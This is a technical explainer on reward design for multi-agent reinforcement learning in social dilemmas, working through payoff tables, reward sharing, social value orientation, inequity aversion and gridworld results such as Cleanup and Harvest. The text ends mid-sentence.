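# Reward design for learning robots in social dilemmas: self-interest, collective benefit and the step to real deployment

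## Social dilemmas among learning robots and the ways to reward them

A learning robot improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Engineers call the method reinforcement learning and the number a reward. When several such robots share a warehouse, a road or a building, a reward that suits each one can still produce a poor result for all of them. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives the example of two agents that must cross the same narrow bridge: each maximises only its own reward, and both end up stuck. ("Agent" is the field's word for anything that observes and acts, whether a physical robot or a figure in a simulator.)

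In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them are worse off if they all do so than if they all cooperate. Reward design means choosing whether each robot's reward depends on its own result, the group's result, or a blend of the two.

### How a robot learns from reward

The rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does is its policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

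return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now. Discounting matters in a dilemma because the harm from selfish behaviour often comes late.

The standard model for several robots is a Markov game. The world is in some state, and each robot observes part of it. The robots all act at once, and their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state. Each robot then receives its own reward, which can depend on what every robot did.

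The simplest way to train robots in a social dilemma is independent learning, in which each robot learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent estimated the return that would follow each action. After every step, it moved its estimate for the action it had just taken towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best next action. It usually chose the action with the highest estimate, without modelling what the other agent was learning.

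The weakness is that each robot's environment keeps changing, because the other robots are learning too. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) notes that a reward function that produces cooperation after 1,000 rounds of training may produce defection after 2,000.

### The payoffs that make a dilemma

Suppose boxes have fallen across an aisle that two warehouse robots both use. If both stop to clear it, each loses one minute. If neither does, each loses two minutes on a detour. If only one clears it, that robot loses three minutes and the other drives through without losing any time. Clearing the aisle is cooperation, and leaving the boxes is defection. In each cell below, robot A's reward comes first.

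| | B clears | B leaves the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A clears** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A leaves the boxes** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Game theorists name the four payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection), S (the "sucker" payoff for a lone cooperator) and T (the temptation payoff for a lone defector). Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when it meets the first three conditions below and at least one of the last two.

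| Condition | In words | Here |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Cooperating together beats defecting together | −1 > −2 |
| R > S | Cooperating together beats cooperating alone | −1 > −3 |
| 2R > T + S | Cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other | −2 > −3 |
| T > R (greed) | Defecting pays when the other cooperates | 0 > −1 |
| P > S (fear) | Defecting pays when the other defects | −2 > −3 |

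The aisle meets all five conditions, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A saves a minute by leaving the boxes, so an independent learner with this reward will gradually learn to leave them. The same is true for B, so both end up with −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

Greed and fear can occur separately, and they call for different remedies. A game with only greed is called Chicken, in which a robot does best by doing the chore only when the other won't. A game with only fear is called a Stag Hunt, in which two robots that already cooperate have no reason to stop, and the difficulty is getting them to start.

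Real robots act over many steps rather than making a single choice. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating or defecting is a property of a whole policy. To test whether a game qualified, they used a measure of behaviour to sort trained policies into cooperators and defectors, matched them against each other, and checked whether the average returns met the inequalities that define a one-shot social dilemma. In their game Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that removed the other from play for a while. Hitting a rival earned no reward in itself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer, and less often when apples were plentiful. Most of the versions that qualified as dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas.

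The same work found that cooperation and defection may differ in how hard they are to learn, which a payoff table can't show. In Gathering, defecting means aiming a beam at a moving rival, which is harder than picking apples, and agents with larger networks defected more. In a second game, where cooperating meant hunting as a pair, agents with larger networks defected less. Leibo and colleagues mention standing aside in a narrow corridor as a form of cooperation that takes coordination, so a robot with every incentive to give way may still not have learned how.

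For larger groups, the test compares the average return of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. A dilemma involves fear if defectors do better when few others cooperate, and greed if they do better when many do. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found mainly greed in Clean Up, one of the nine simulated dilemmas in *SocialJax*. Agents in Clean Up earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river stays clean. Three cleaners are enough to start the apples growing, and after that an extra agent does better by eating than by cleaning.

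### Four reward structures

An *individual reward* depends only on what the robot itself achieves. The payoffs in the aisle table are individual rewards. Such rewards are easy to compute and learn from, but they leave the dilemma unchanged.

A *team reward* gives every robot the same number, computed from what the group achieves. Switching between an individual reward and a team reward can take a very small edit. In the simulated foraging task of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), finding a food pellet is worth 50 points. The finder keeps all the points under the local reward, while all the agents split them equally under the global reward.

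A *weighted mixture* lies between purely individual and purely collective rewards. Each robot's reward depends partly on its own result and partly on the others' results. The designer chooses the weight and writes it into the reward function. This changes the reward each robot learns from without transferring any reward between robots.

*Transfers* move reward from one robot to another. A group can agree on a reward exchange, a fixed rule under which each robot keeps part of its reward and gives the rest to the others. Or one learning robot can send another an incentive reward to influence what it learns. In the aisle example, B loses one minute by clearing and saves A two, whatever A does, so any transfer from A worth between one and two minutes leaves both better off.

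### Working the mixture on the aisle

If each robot puts weight w on the other's reward and 1 − w on its own, both still score −1 when they clear the boxes together and −2 when they both leave them, because their payoffs are equal in those cases. When only one robot clears, it now scores (1 − w)(−3) + w(0) = −3 + 3w, and the defector scores (1 − w)(0) + w(−3) = −3w.

| w | Other clears: clear / leave | Other leaves: clear / leave | Better choice |
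|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 / 0 | −3 / −2 | Leave |
| 1/4 | −1 / −0.75 | −2.25 / −2 | Leave |
| 1/3 | −1 / −1 | −2 / −2 | Tie |
| 1/2 | −1 / −1.5 | −1.5 / −2 | Clear |

Clearing is better against a robot that clears when −1 > −3w, and against one that leaves the boxes when −3 + 3w > −2. Both conditions simplify to w > 1/3. The threshold is the same in both cases because clearing always delays the robot by one minute and saves the other robot two minutes, so it is better whenever 2w > 1 − w.

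The threshold depends on the payoffs in this table. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked through a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4, where a player who cooperates gives up one point and the other player gains three. In that game, a weight of just over a quarter is enough. They define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. This level is three quarters in their game and two thirds in the aisle.

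Many robotics papers express the same weight as an angle. Social value orientation (SVO) comes from psychology, where it describes how a person divides rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to cars with the formula

utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° it counts only the other's reward. At −45° it is competitive and gains from the other's loss. In the aisle, clearing gives the robot a net gain when 2 sin θ > cos θ, so tan θ must be above 1/2 and θ above about 26.6°. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* interprets tan θ as the value of one point for the other person, measured in one's own points. At 26.6°, each minute saved for the other robot counts as half a minute of the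 robot's own time, so saving two minutes offsets the one minute it takes to clear the aisle. The two scales are related by tan θ = w/(1 − w).

A second formula goes by the same name. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses the cosine and sine version for learning agents, replacing the single other's reward with the average reward of all the others. It contrasts this with an earlier version that sets a target angle and subtracts a penalty when the actual angle differs from it. The actual angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own.

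The two can behave differently at the same setting. Adding 3 to every payoff in the aisle removes the negative numbers and leaves the dilemma intact. If the target is 45°, two robots that both leave the boxes earn 1 each, hit the target exactly and incur no penalty. A lone clearer earns 0, misses the target by 45° and is penalized. The penalty can remove greed, but it makes fear worse. With a 45° target, no penalty weight will make clearing the better reply to a robot that leaves the boxes, but a target of 90° can.

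Guo and colleagues used the penalty version, and their results fit this. In Harvest: Open, where apples regrow only if the agents leave enough of them on the map, the return was about 80 with a target of 0°, 68 at 45° and 255 at 90°. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with this kind of penalty. When agents differed in how much they could earn, low earners learned to fire on high earners because that narrowed the gap.

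### Why a team reward does not settle the matter

At w = 1/2, each robot's score is half the group's total, which is effectively a team reward. The last row of the table shows that clearing is then the better choice. Why not reward every group of robots this way?

A team reward makes it harder for a robot to learn which of its own actions help. Suppose ten robots each bring in a number of parcels that varies at random from run to run, independently of the others. A robot that tries something new has to detect the effect against the random variation of all ten robots, whereas under an individual reward it would face only its own. The variance is ten times as large, so the robot needs roughly ten times as many runs to detect an improvement. With a hundred robots, it would need roughly a hundred times as many. Working out which robot's actions produced a shared result is the problem of credit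 assignment. Robots in a team face it in addition to the problem that even a lone robot has of working out which of its many past actions led to its latest reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that learning agents struggle to distinguish a teammate's experiments from chance, and that seeing only part of the scene makes this harder.

When robots share a reward, idle ones receive it too. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) notes that lazy agents receive more than they contributed and have little reason to improve, while diligent agents receive less than their good actions deserved because the lazy ones lower the total. An idle robot would in fact raise its own reward by helping, but the reward signal is not clear enough for it to learn this. Staying idle can even keep the shared reward higher for a time.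 *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that once one agent has learned something useful, a second may stop exploring, since its clumsy early attempts would disturb the first and lower the reward for both.

The best balance between individual and team reward varies from task to task. When Guo and colleagues trained agents on Clean Up, individual reward produced a return of 0, team reward about 970, and an equal mixture of the two about 1,780. The mixture's return had a standard deviation of 340 across training runs, but its lead over team reward was more than twice that. In another of their games, where agents gain by giving tokens to each other, team reward did much better than every mixture.

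Designers have tried to fix the reward signal while keeping the common goal. The difference reward gives a robot the group's result minus what that result would have been without its contribution. A newer method, in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), uses a language model's rankings to turn a sparse team reward into individual rewards at each step. In a simulated rescue task, one agent lost reward whenever it did nothing useful while its teammate made real progress.

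### Training robots together

Extra information during training can also help. In centralised training with decentralised execution, robots are first trained, usually in a simulator, by a program that can use any information, including the full state of the world and what every robot is doing. After training, each robot acts alone, using only information from its own sensors. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls such methods the most common in the field.

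The usual approach is to add a central critic, a second network that estimates how good a situation is for the team. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the robot's policy as a function of its own observation only, and the critic as a function of the whole state and everyone's actions. Because the critic takes in all the actions, it can help separate one robot's contribution to the result from the others' contributions. The robots run without the critic at execution time.

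Central training changes the information available during learning, but it does not determine what the robots are rewarded for. It also does not always improve performance. Guo and colleagues found that a central critic did well in Clean Up but did worse in two other games than independent learners trained on the same team reward. They attributed its less stable training to the large amount of input the critic has to process.

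It is often combined with parameter sharing, in which all the robots run copies of one network and the experience of each helps to train it. *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (2024) relied on this so that a new robot could join a team and use the existing policy without further training. However, copies that observe the same thing behave the same way, which is awkward at a doorway where one robot should go first. A common fix, described in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), is to add an identity number to each agent's observations.

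Sharing a network does not by itself make agents cooperate. In Guo and colleagues' main runs, the agents shared a network, and individual rewards still led mostly to selfish behaviour. Each update favours the actions that raised the reward of the agent that took them, so if leaving the boxes raised an agent's reward, every copy learns to leave the boxes.

### Who sets the rewards

All of this is easiest when one organisation owns every robot. A warehouse operator cares about the total number of parcels handled and can choose whatever rewards increase it. If its robots are caught in a dilemma, the operator's own reward function caused it, and the operator can change that function. It can also train the robots together.

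Robots with different owners each have their own rewards. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) formally separates the robots that the designer trains from partners whose behaviour the designer doesn't control. Central training can also be infeasible where privacy matters or where no central infrastructure exists, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025).

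On a public road some of the other "owners" are human drivers, and nobody can set their SVO. Schwarting and colleagues had their software estimate it from how each driver moved, and cut the error in predicting drivers' paths by 25% compared with a model that left out interaction between the cars. (The cars in that work planned their moves with a model of the game and did not learn them by trial and error.)

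In the aisle example, an owner who acts alone in making a robot care about others can end up worse off. If robot A puts a weight above 1/3 on B's reward, A will clear the boxes whatever B does. If B's owner leaves B selfish, B drives through. A's owner then loses three minutes each time, compared with two if both robots were selfish. Willis and colleagues make the general objection that adopting built-in concern for others may not be rational for a self-interested party.

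Their alternative is a contract that commits both owners' robots to hand over slightly more than a third of whatever they gain or lose. Clearing then becomes the better choice for each robot, so both clear. Each owner loses one minute instead of two, which gives both a reason to sign. But the scheme needs a currency that both sides value equally and a way to enforce the deal, such as a court or a self-executing program. *SPARCAS* (2019) takes a related approach to collision avoidance among competing robots, using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which self-interested parties still produce a good joint result.

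## Simulated commons: how much reward agents must share before they cooperate

In the aisle example, the designer knows all four payoffs and can calculate how much reward each robot must share. Most robot tasks run for thousands of steps, and nobody can list their payoffs in advance. Researchers therefore train agents in small simulated worlds under different reward rules and look for the point at which the group begins to cooperate. Nearly all of these worlds are gridworlds, flat maps of squares on which an agent moves one square or turns at each step.

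### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues set the pattern in 2017 with two games. In Gathering, agents fired at each other more when apples were scarce, and the payoffs were usually those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which both greed and fear encourage defection. Greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents each get some by taking turns removing each other.

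In the hunting game Wolfpack, two agents chase a prey. When either touches it, every hunter within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing this bonus or widening the distance made joint captures more common. Some agents cooperated by meeting up first and then hunting side by side, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack's payoffs matched a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

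Leibo and colleagues also varied how much weight agents gave to distant rewards, and in both games the agents that gave them more weight defected more. In Gathering, the likely reason is that firing at a rival brings no immediate reward and helps only later, when the agent can collect apples without interference. So a designer can't assume that far-sighted robots will cooperate.

### A public good and a commons

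Dilemmas in larger groups come in two broad kinds. In a public goods dilemma, someone must give up some of their own reward to supply what everybody uses, and each is tempted to free-ride by using it while leaving others to supply it. In a commons dilemma, everybody draws on a shared stock, and each is tempted to take too much. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) described a five-agent game of each kind in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and both have become standard tests.

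Cleanup (spelled Clean Up in later versions) is the public goods game. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect in an orchard, which lies some distance from the water they must keep clean. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water, and above a threshold none grow. The game starts just above that threshold, so no agent can earn anything until one leaves the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns no points, and the agents near the orchard get the apples that grow as a result.

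Harvest is the commons. Each apple is again worth 1 point, and a picked apple grows back faster when other apples remain nearby. The version in SocialJax, the suite by Guo and colleagues, uses these chances of regrowth at each step:

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
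| 0 | 0 | never |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains one point immediately but stops any more from growing there. It bears only part of that loss, because other agents would have picked most of the future apples.

Hughes and colleagues call both games intertemporal because defecting is always the best choice over a short enough horizon. A learning agent that defects benefits within a few steps, but the harm comes much later, mixed with the effects of everything the other agents have done in the meantime.

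### How to read a Schelling diagram

A payoff table for seven agents would need seven dimensions, but a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, needs only two lines. The horizontal axis shows how many of the *other* agents cooperate. One line shows an agent's payoff if it also cooperates, and the second shows its payoff if it defects.

Suppose each of seven robots can do a chore that costs it 1 point and gives each of the other six half a point. The two lines then run through these values:

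| Others who do the chore | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for doing it** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Payoff for skipping it** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A robot gets 1 point more by skipping the chore in every column, so both fear (the gap on the left) and greed (the gap on the right) are motives to skip. Yet each of the seven robots gets 2 points if everyone does the chore and 0 if nobody does. If the lines crossed, only one of the two motives would be present, and the crossing point would be the number of cooperators at which an agent's best choice changes.

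In a gridworld, the experimenter first needs some agents that cooperate and some that defect, so Hughes and colleagues forced these behaviours by changing the rules for some agents. In Harvest, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples where they were sparse. In Cleanup, they stopped the free-riders from cleaning and gave the remaining agents a small group reward. The resulting diagrams confirmed that both games are dilemmas.

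### The self-interest level in one-shot games

A diagram shows that a dilemma exists, but not how much shared reward would remove it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure that with a reward exchange, in which every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents:

reward after exchange = s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

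The self-interest level, written s\*, is the largest value of s at which cooperating is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the paper's versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt, s\* is 2/3, the same value as in the aisle example.

With seven robots, the one that does the chore bears s of the 1-point loss. The other six gain 3 points between them and pass back (1 − s)/6 of that, which comes to (1 − s)/2. The robot benefits from doing the chore when (1 − s)/2 > s, so s must be below 1/3. With only two robots, and all 3 points going to the single partner, s must be below 3/4. The chore adds a net 2 points to the group's total in both cases, but in the larger group each robot receives a smaller share of any one partner's reward.

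The ratio of the share a robot keeps of its own reward to the share it receives of one other robot's reward doesn't have this problem. At the threshold, it is 3:1 for both group sizes, the same as the ratio of the others' total gain from the chore to the doer's loss. In general, a chore becomes worth doing when the keep-to-receive ratio falls below b/c, where b is the others' total gain and c is the doer's loss.

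The level is never below 1/n, because at s = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total (a team reward), and in a dilemma cooperation always raises the total.

Splitting shared reward equally can make agents give away more than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, each of whom can help only the next one. With an equal split, each player must give away two fifths of its reward before they all cooperate. If each player gives reward only to the player who can help it, a quarter is enough for them to cooperate. Robots that mostly affect their nearest neighbours are in a similar position, so a designer who knows which robots affect each other can let each one keep more of its own reward.

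### Measuring the level by training

Agents in a gridworld can cooperate to different degrees, for example by cleaning a little or a lot. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates s\* as the largest s at which separately trained agents earn as much in total as agents trained on a team reward.

They chose a difficult starting point on purpose. If agents that have already learned to be selfish turn cooperative at some value of s, then cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. The training had two phases:

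1. One agent learned the game alone. The researchers then added agents one at a time, each rewarded only for its own result, until the game was full.
2. Starting from these agents, they lowered s in nine stages, from a keep-to-receive ratio of 20:1 down to 1:1, the team reward.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Each agent had its own network, so the agents could settle into different roles. The researchers then used a statistical test to find the largest s at which total reward was not significantly below the best.

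The games came from Melting Pot, a public suite of multi-agent test games. In the first phase of its seven-agent Commons Harvest, all five runs kept the apples growing with two to four agents, but with five or more, the agents stripped the map early in each episode and nothing grew back. As the group grew, each agent bore a smaller share of the future loss from picking an apple, until overharvesting earned it more reward.

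Reward exchange reversed this. The table gives the total reward at the end of training, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Keep-to-receive ratio | s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 5:2 | 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 2:1 | 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 5:3 | 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level of Commons Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33, and that of Clean Up between 0.25 and 0.29. At these levels, each of the seven agents gives away about 70 to 75% of what it earns but still weighs its own apple at least twice as heavily as any other agent's.

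In Clean Up without exchange, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left for the orchard once apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had stopped growing. With exchange, one of the three became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

The threshold for Commons Harvest looks solid, since total reward nearly doubles between 3:1 and 5:2. The threshold for Clean Up is less certain. The researchers counted 5:2 as worse than 2:1 because the p-value was 0.06 and their cut-off was 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the two games would have had the same threshold.

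The amount of sharing needed also depends on where training starts. In a second set of runs, the researchers skipped the selfish phase and put agents that had only played alone straight into the full group. These agents learned to cooperate even when s was slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. Agents that kept all their own reward still failed to cooperate. So s\* is best understood as the amount of sharing that gets a group out of a selfish habit. A designer who trains robots from scratch may need less, at the risk that some training runs will become selfish and stay that way.

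The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 point to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 points split among everyone. Red gives the eater more immediately, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green gains later, when the others eat the new green ones. Agents that started in a full group never learned this and ate almost nothing but red. Those that started alone and gained partners one by one did learn it, and reward exchange slightly lowered their total reward. A group that behaves selfishly may therefore have failed to learn what benefits each member, in which case sharing rewards is the wrong remedy.

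### Nine games and the 95% rule

SocialJax makes it practical to run such comparisons on many games. It runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor, and training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot on the same machine. Guo and colleagues used it to try five levels of exchange in each of nine games. They use the inverse ratio, dividing the weight on another agent's reward by the weight on one's own. A ratio of 0 is individual reward, 1 is team reward, and 0.5 corresponds to 2:1 above.

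For each game they picked the smallest ratio whose return reached 95% of the best ratio's return. They allowed this 5% gap because returns vary by chance between runs.

| Game | What cooperating means | Individual reward | Smallest sufficient ratio | Return there | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 0.25 | 727 | 726 |
| Coins | Leaving the other agent's coins | 39 | 0.5 | 162 | 164 |
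| Clean Up | Cleaning the river | 0 | 0.5 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward others | 232 | 0.5 | 415 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collecting "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 0.5 | 260 | 227 |
| Harvest: Closed | Leaving apples to regrow, in two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 0.75 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, with two entrances to each room | 69 | 0.75 | 328 | 342 |
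| Harvest: Open | The same, with no rooms | 67 | 1 | 420 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which triple in number | 105 | 1 | 505 | 505 |

Individual reward was not enough to produce cooperation in any of the nine games, but in seven of them agents did not need a full team reward. In Clean Up, agents that exchanged part of their reward cleaned about as many river tiles as agents on a team reward (107 against 110) but earned far more. Their advantage must have come largely from picking apples, the part of the task where a personal reward gives the clearest signal.

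The SVO agents, which receive a penalty for missing a target balance between their own reward and the others', did worse than agents with the best exchange ratio in eight of the nine games, even at the most altruistic setting, and matched them in Coins. In Clean Up, the SVO return rose from 0.02 at a target of 0° to 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. In Harvest: Open, the most altruistic agents left more apples on the map than team-reward agents did (38 against 24) but earned much less. Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may leave apples for others to pick, which wastes part of the harvest if every agent does it.

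The two sets of exchange experiments agree on Clean Up, at 2:1, but not on Harvest. Willis and colleagues found 5:2 sufficient, a ratio of 0.4 on the SocialJax scale, whereas in Harvest: Open a ratio of 0.5 produced only two thirds of the best return. Part of the difference may come from the maps and the training. Another part comes from defining the threshold by the best result in the experiment, which makes it easy to reach if that result is poor. In the Melting Pot version, even seven cooperating agents together earned less than one agent playing alone, so all of them would have done better if six had stayed out of the way and shared the seventh's harvest. The threshold also depends on the strict 95% cutoff. In Harvest: Open, a ratio of 0.75 returned 393, just short of the 399 it needed.

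The Schelling diagrams for Harvest also differ. Willis and colleagues found that defecting always brought an agent more reward than cooperating, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it did so only when some others were also defecting, and that a single defector badly hurt everyone else. Each team drew its cooperators and defectors from its own trained agents, so each diagram describes one pair of behaviours on one map, and another pair can give a different kind of dilemma.

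### Penalties for inequality

Reward exchange ignores how the total is divided. Hughes and colleagues took a different approach from behavioural economics, where *inequity aversion* means a dislike of unequal outcomes. Each agent's reward becomes

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead of others)

The researchers liken the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Since apples arrive at different moments, they compare running scores that fade over time rather than single rewards. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

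In the aisle example, guilt encourages cooperation and envy discourages it. A robot that leaves the boxes while the other clears them comes out 3 minutes ahead, so guilt lowers its score from 0 to −3β. Helping to clear them scores −1, so it becomes the better choice once β is above 1/3. Envy lowers the lone clearer's score from −3 to −3 − 3α, which gives it even more reason to defect.

In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt, and one envious agent out of five was enough to help. Agents in that game could fire a beam that fined others, so an envious agent that fell behind could reduce its envy penalty by fining whoever was overharvesting. This made agents less likely to learn to overharvest. Guilt worked better in Cleanup, but only if enough of the agents had it. Both penalties also gave earlier feedback, because a gap in scores opens as soon as someone defects, long before the apples run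 out.

All this assumes that a lower score means someone else has defected. Demir and colleagues consider agents that earn less whatever the others do. Their example game has the same four payoffs as the aisle, except that one player loses 5 more points in every outcome. Suppose robot B has a route that always takes five minutes longer. If both robots clear the boxes, B scores −6 and A scores −1, a gap of 5. If B leaves the boxes to A, B scores −5 and A scores −3, a gap of 2. Defecting reduces B's envy penalty from 5α to 2α, so the fairness term pushes B towards the selfish choice.

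The inequity penalty backfired in a ten-agent Harvest game in which half the agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other half earned 0.5. The low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took all the remaining apples.

Their correction compares each agent with its own record:

adjusted score = (current score − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

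In the aisle with the longer route, both robots now score 0.67 when both clear. If B leaves A to clear the boxes, B scores 1 and A scores 0, so comparing their scores again identifies the defector. Demir and colleagues also gave agents with more influence a larger penalty weight, 6 versus 4 in this version of Harvest. They also removed the need for agents to know everyone's scores at every step. Each agent instead kept estimates of the scores and updated them from the agents it could see.

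Over ten training runs, the revised methods reached cooperation faster in a two-agent coin game, and in Harvest low earners no longer singled out high earners when they fired. Because the experiments combined all three changes, they don't show how much the adjusted score contributed. The adjustment is also weak because it relies on the highest score an agent has reached so far, and a robot that has never learned to do its job well can reach its own maximum while doing very little.

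### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality. For two agents, their utility is

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, not the envy weight above. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted mixture. As ρ falls, unequal results count for less, and for very large negative values u depends only on whichever agent has the lower return.

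The main Cleanup test used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Suppose two robots divide 10 points. An equal split gives u = 5 under any ρ. If one robot takes 1 point and leaves 9 to the other, the plain mixture gives it 6.6, which strongly favours self-sacrifice over equal sharing. Setting ρ = 0.2 lowers that value to 5.1 and almost removes the advantage. With the same ρ, taking 9 points and leaving 1 gives 2.2.

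In that test, two agents had a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Over ten runs the results were:

| Reward | Total reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Team reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Individual reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

Under a team reward, one of the two agents did all the cleaning. This pair cleaned nearly as often as the pair with the combined formula, but each unit of cleaning produced about 60% more reward when both agents took part. Relying on a single specialist worked well in the seven-agent Clean Up of Willis and colleagues, where several others also cleaned at times, but it works badly when one cleaner can't keep up.

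In Harvest, agents trained with the combined formula earned 0.72 per step, against 0.58 with a team reward and 0.49 with individual reward, though with only one random seed. The selfish agents had the most equal outcome, 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality, because they stripped the map together. Fairness had little effect in this game, and changing ρ from 1 to −1 in a five-agent test made no real difference. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy had a strong effect in the same game, but their agents used the beam to punish, which Wei and colleagues report their own agents tended not to do.

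### From grid squares to robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot. The reasoning about incentives carries over to real robots better than the measured numbers do, because a real robot's costs and benefits differ from those in the simulations. A chore becomes worth doing when the keep-to-receive ratio falls below the chore's benefit divided by its cost, whether the agent is a delivery cart or a figure on a grid.

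Energy is the clearest case. In Clean Up, cleaning takes only time that an agent could have spent picking apples, but a robot would also use battery charge. If a chore gives the other robots 2.5 points in total and takes 1 point from the robot that does it, the threshold is 5:2, as in Commons Harvest. If energy use raises that robot's loss to 1.5 points, the threshold falls to 5:3, and in a group of seven each robot can keep 22% of its reward instead of 29%. If a designer copied the gridworld ratio, the robots would skip the chore.

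Sensing matters most where mistakes are permanent. SocialJax agents see an 11 × 11 grid in which a number correctly identifies every object. In Harvest, cooperating depends on telling whether an apple is the last in its patch. If a robot gets this wrong once in every hundred picks that matter, a patch has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred such picks, however well the reward is designed. Actions fail too, and this can change which form of cooperation is best. When Wei and colleagues made the cleaning beam reliable, the number of runs in which both agents cleaned fell from nine to six.

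Robots also face sudden changes that a fixed game leaves out. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) disrupted a small commons of two agents and 16 apples. They scored each run on how well the group withstood the disruption and recovered, then trained a reward function to give higher total reward to runs that scored better. Agents that combined this learned reward with their individual reward exhausted the apples less often. The benefit of mixing individual and collective reward seems to persist under some disruption, at least on an 8 × 8 grid.

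Continuous motion makes learning slower and harder. On a grid, giving way takes one step, whereas a robot has to brake, steer and judge the other agent's speed. Engineers also can't easily repeat the measurements on hardware, because at one step per second, a single 18-million-step stage of Willis and colleagues' procedure would take about 208 days.

Finally, nearly all of these methods require each agent to know what the others earn. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, argue that this is often unrealistic, and offer a method that uses only an agent's own reward. The agent learns to estimate the return, Q, that follows from its own action together with the other agent's. It also learns to predict how the other will respond to each action it might take. It then chooses actions by

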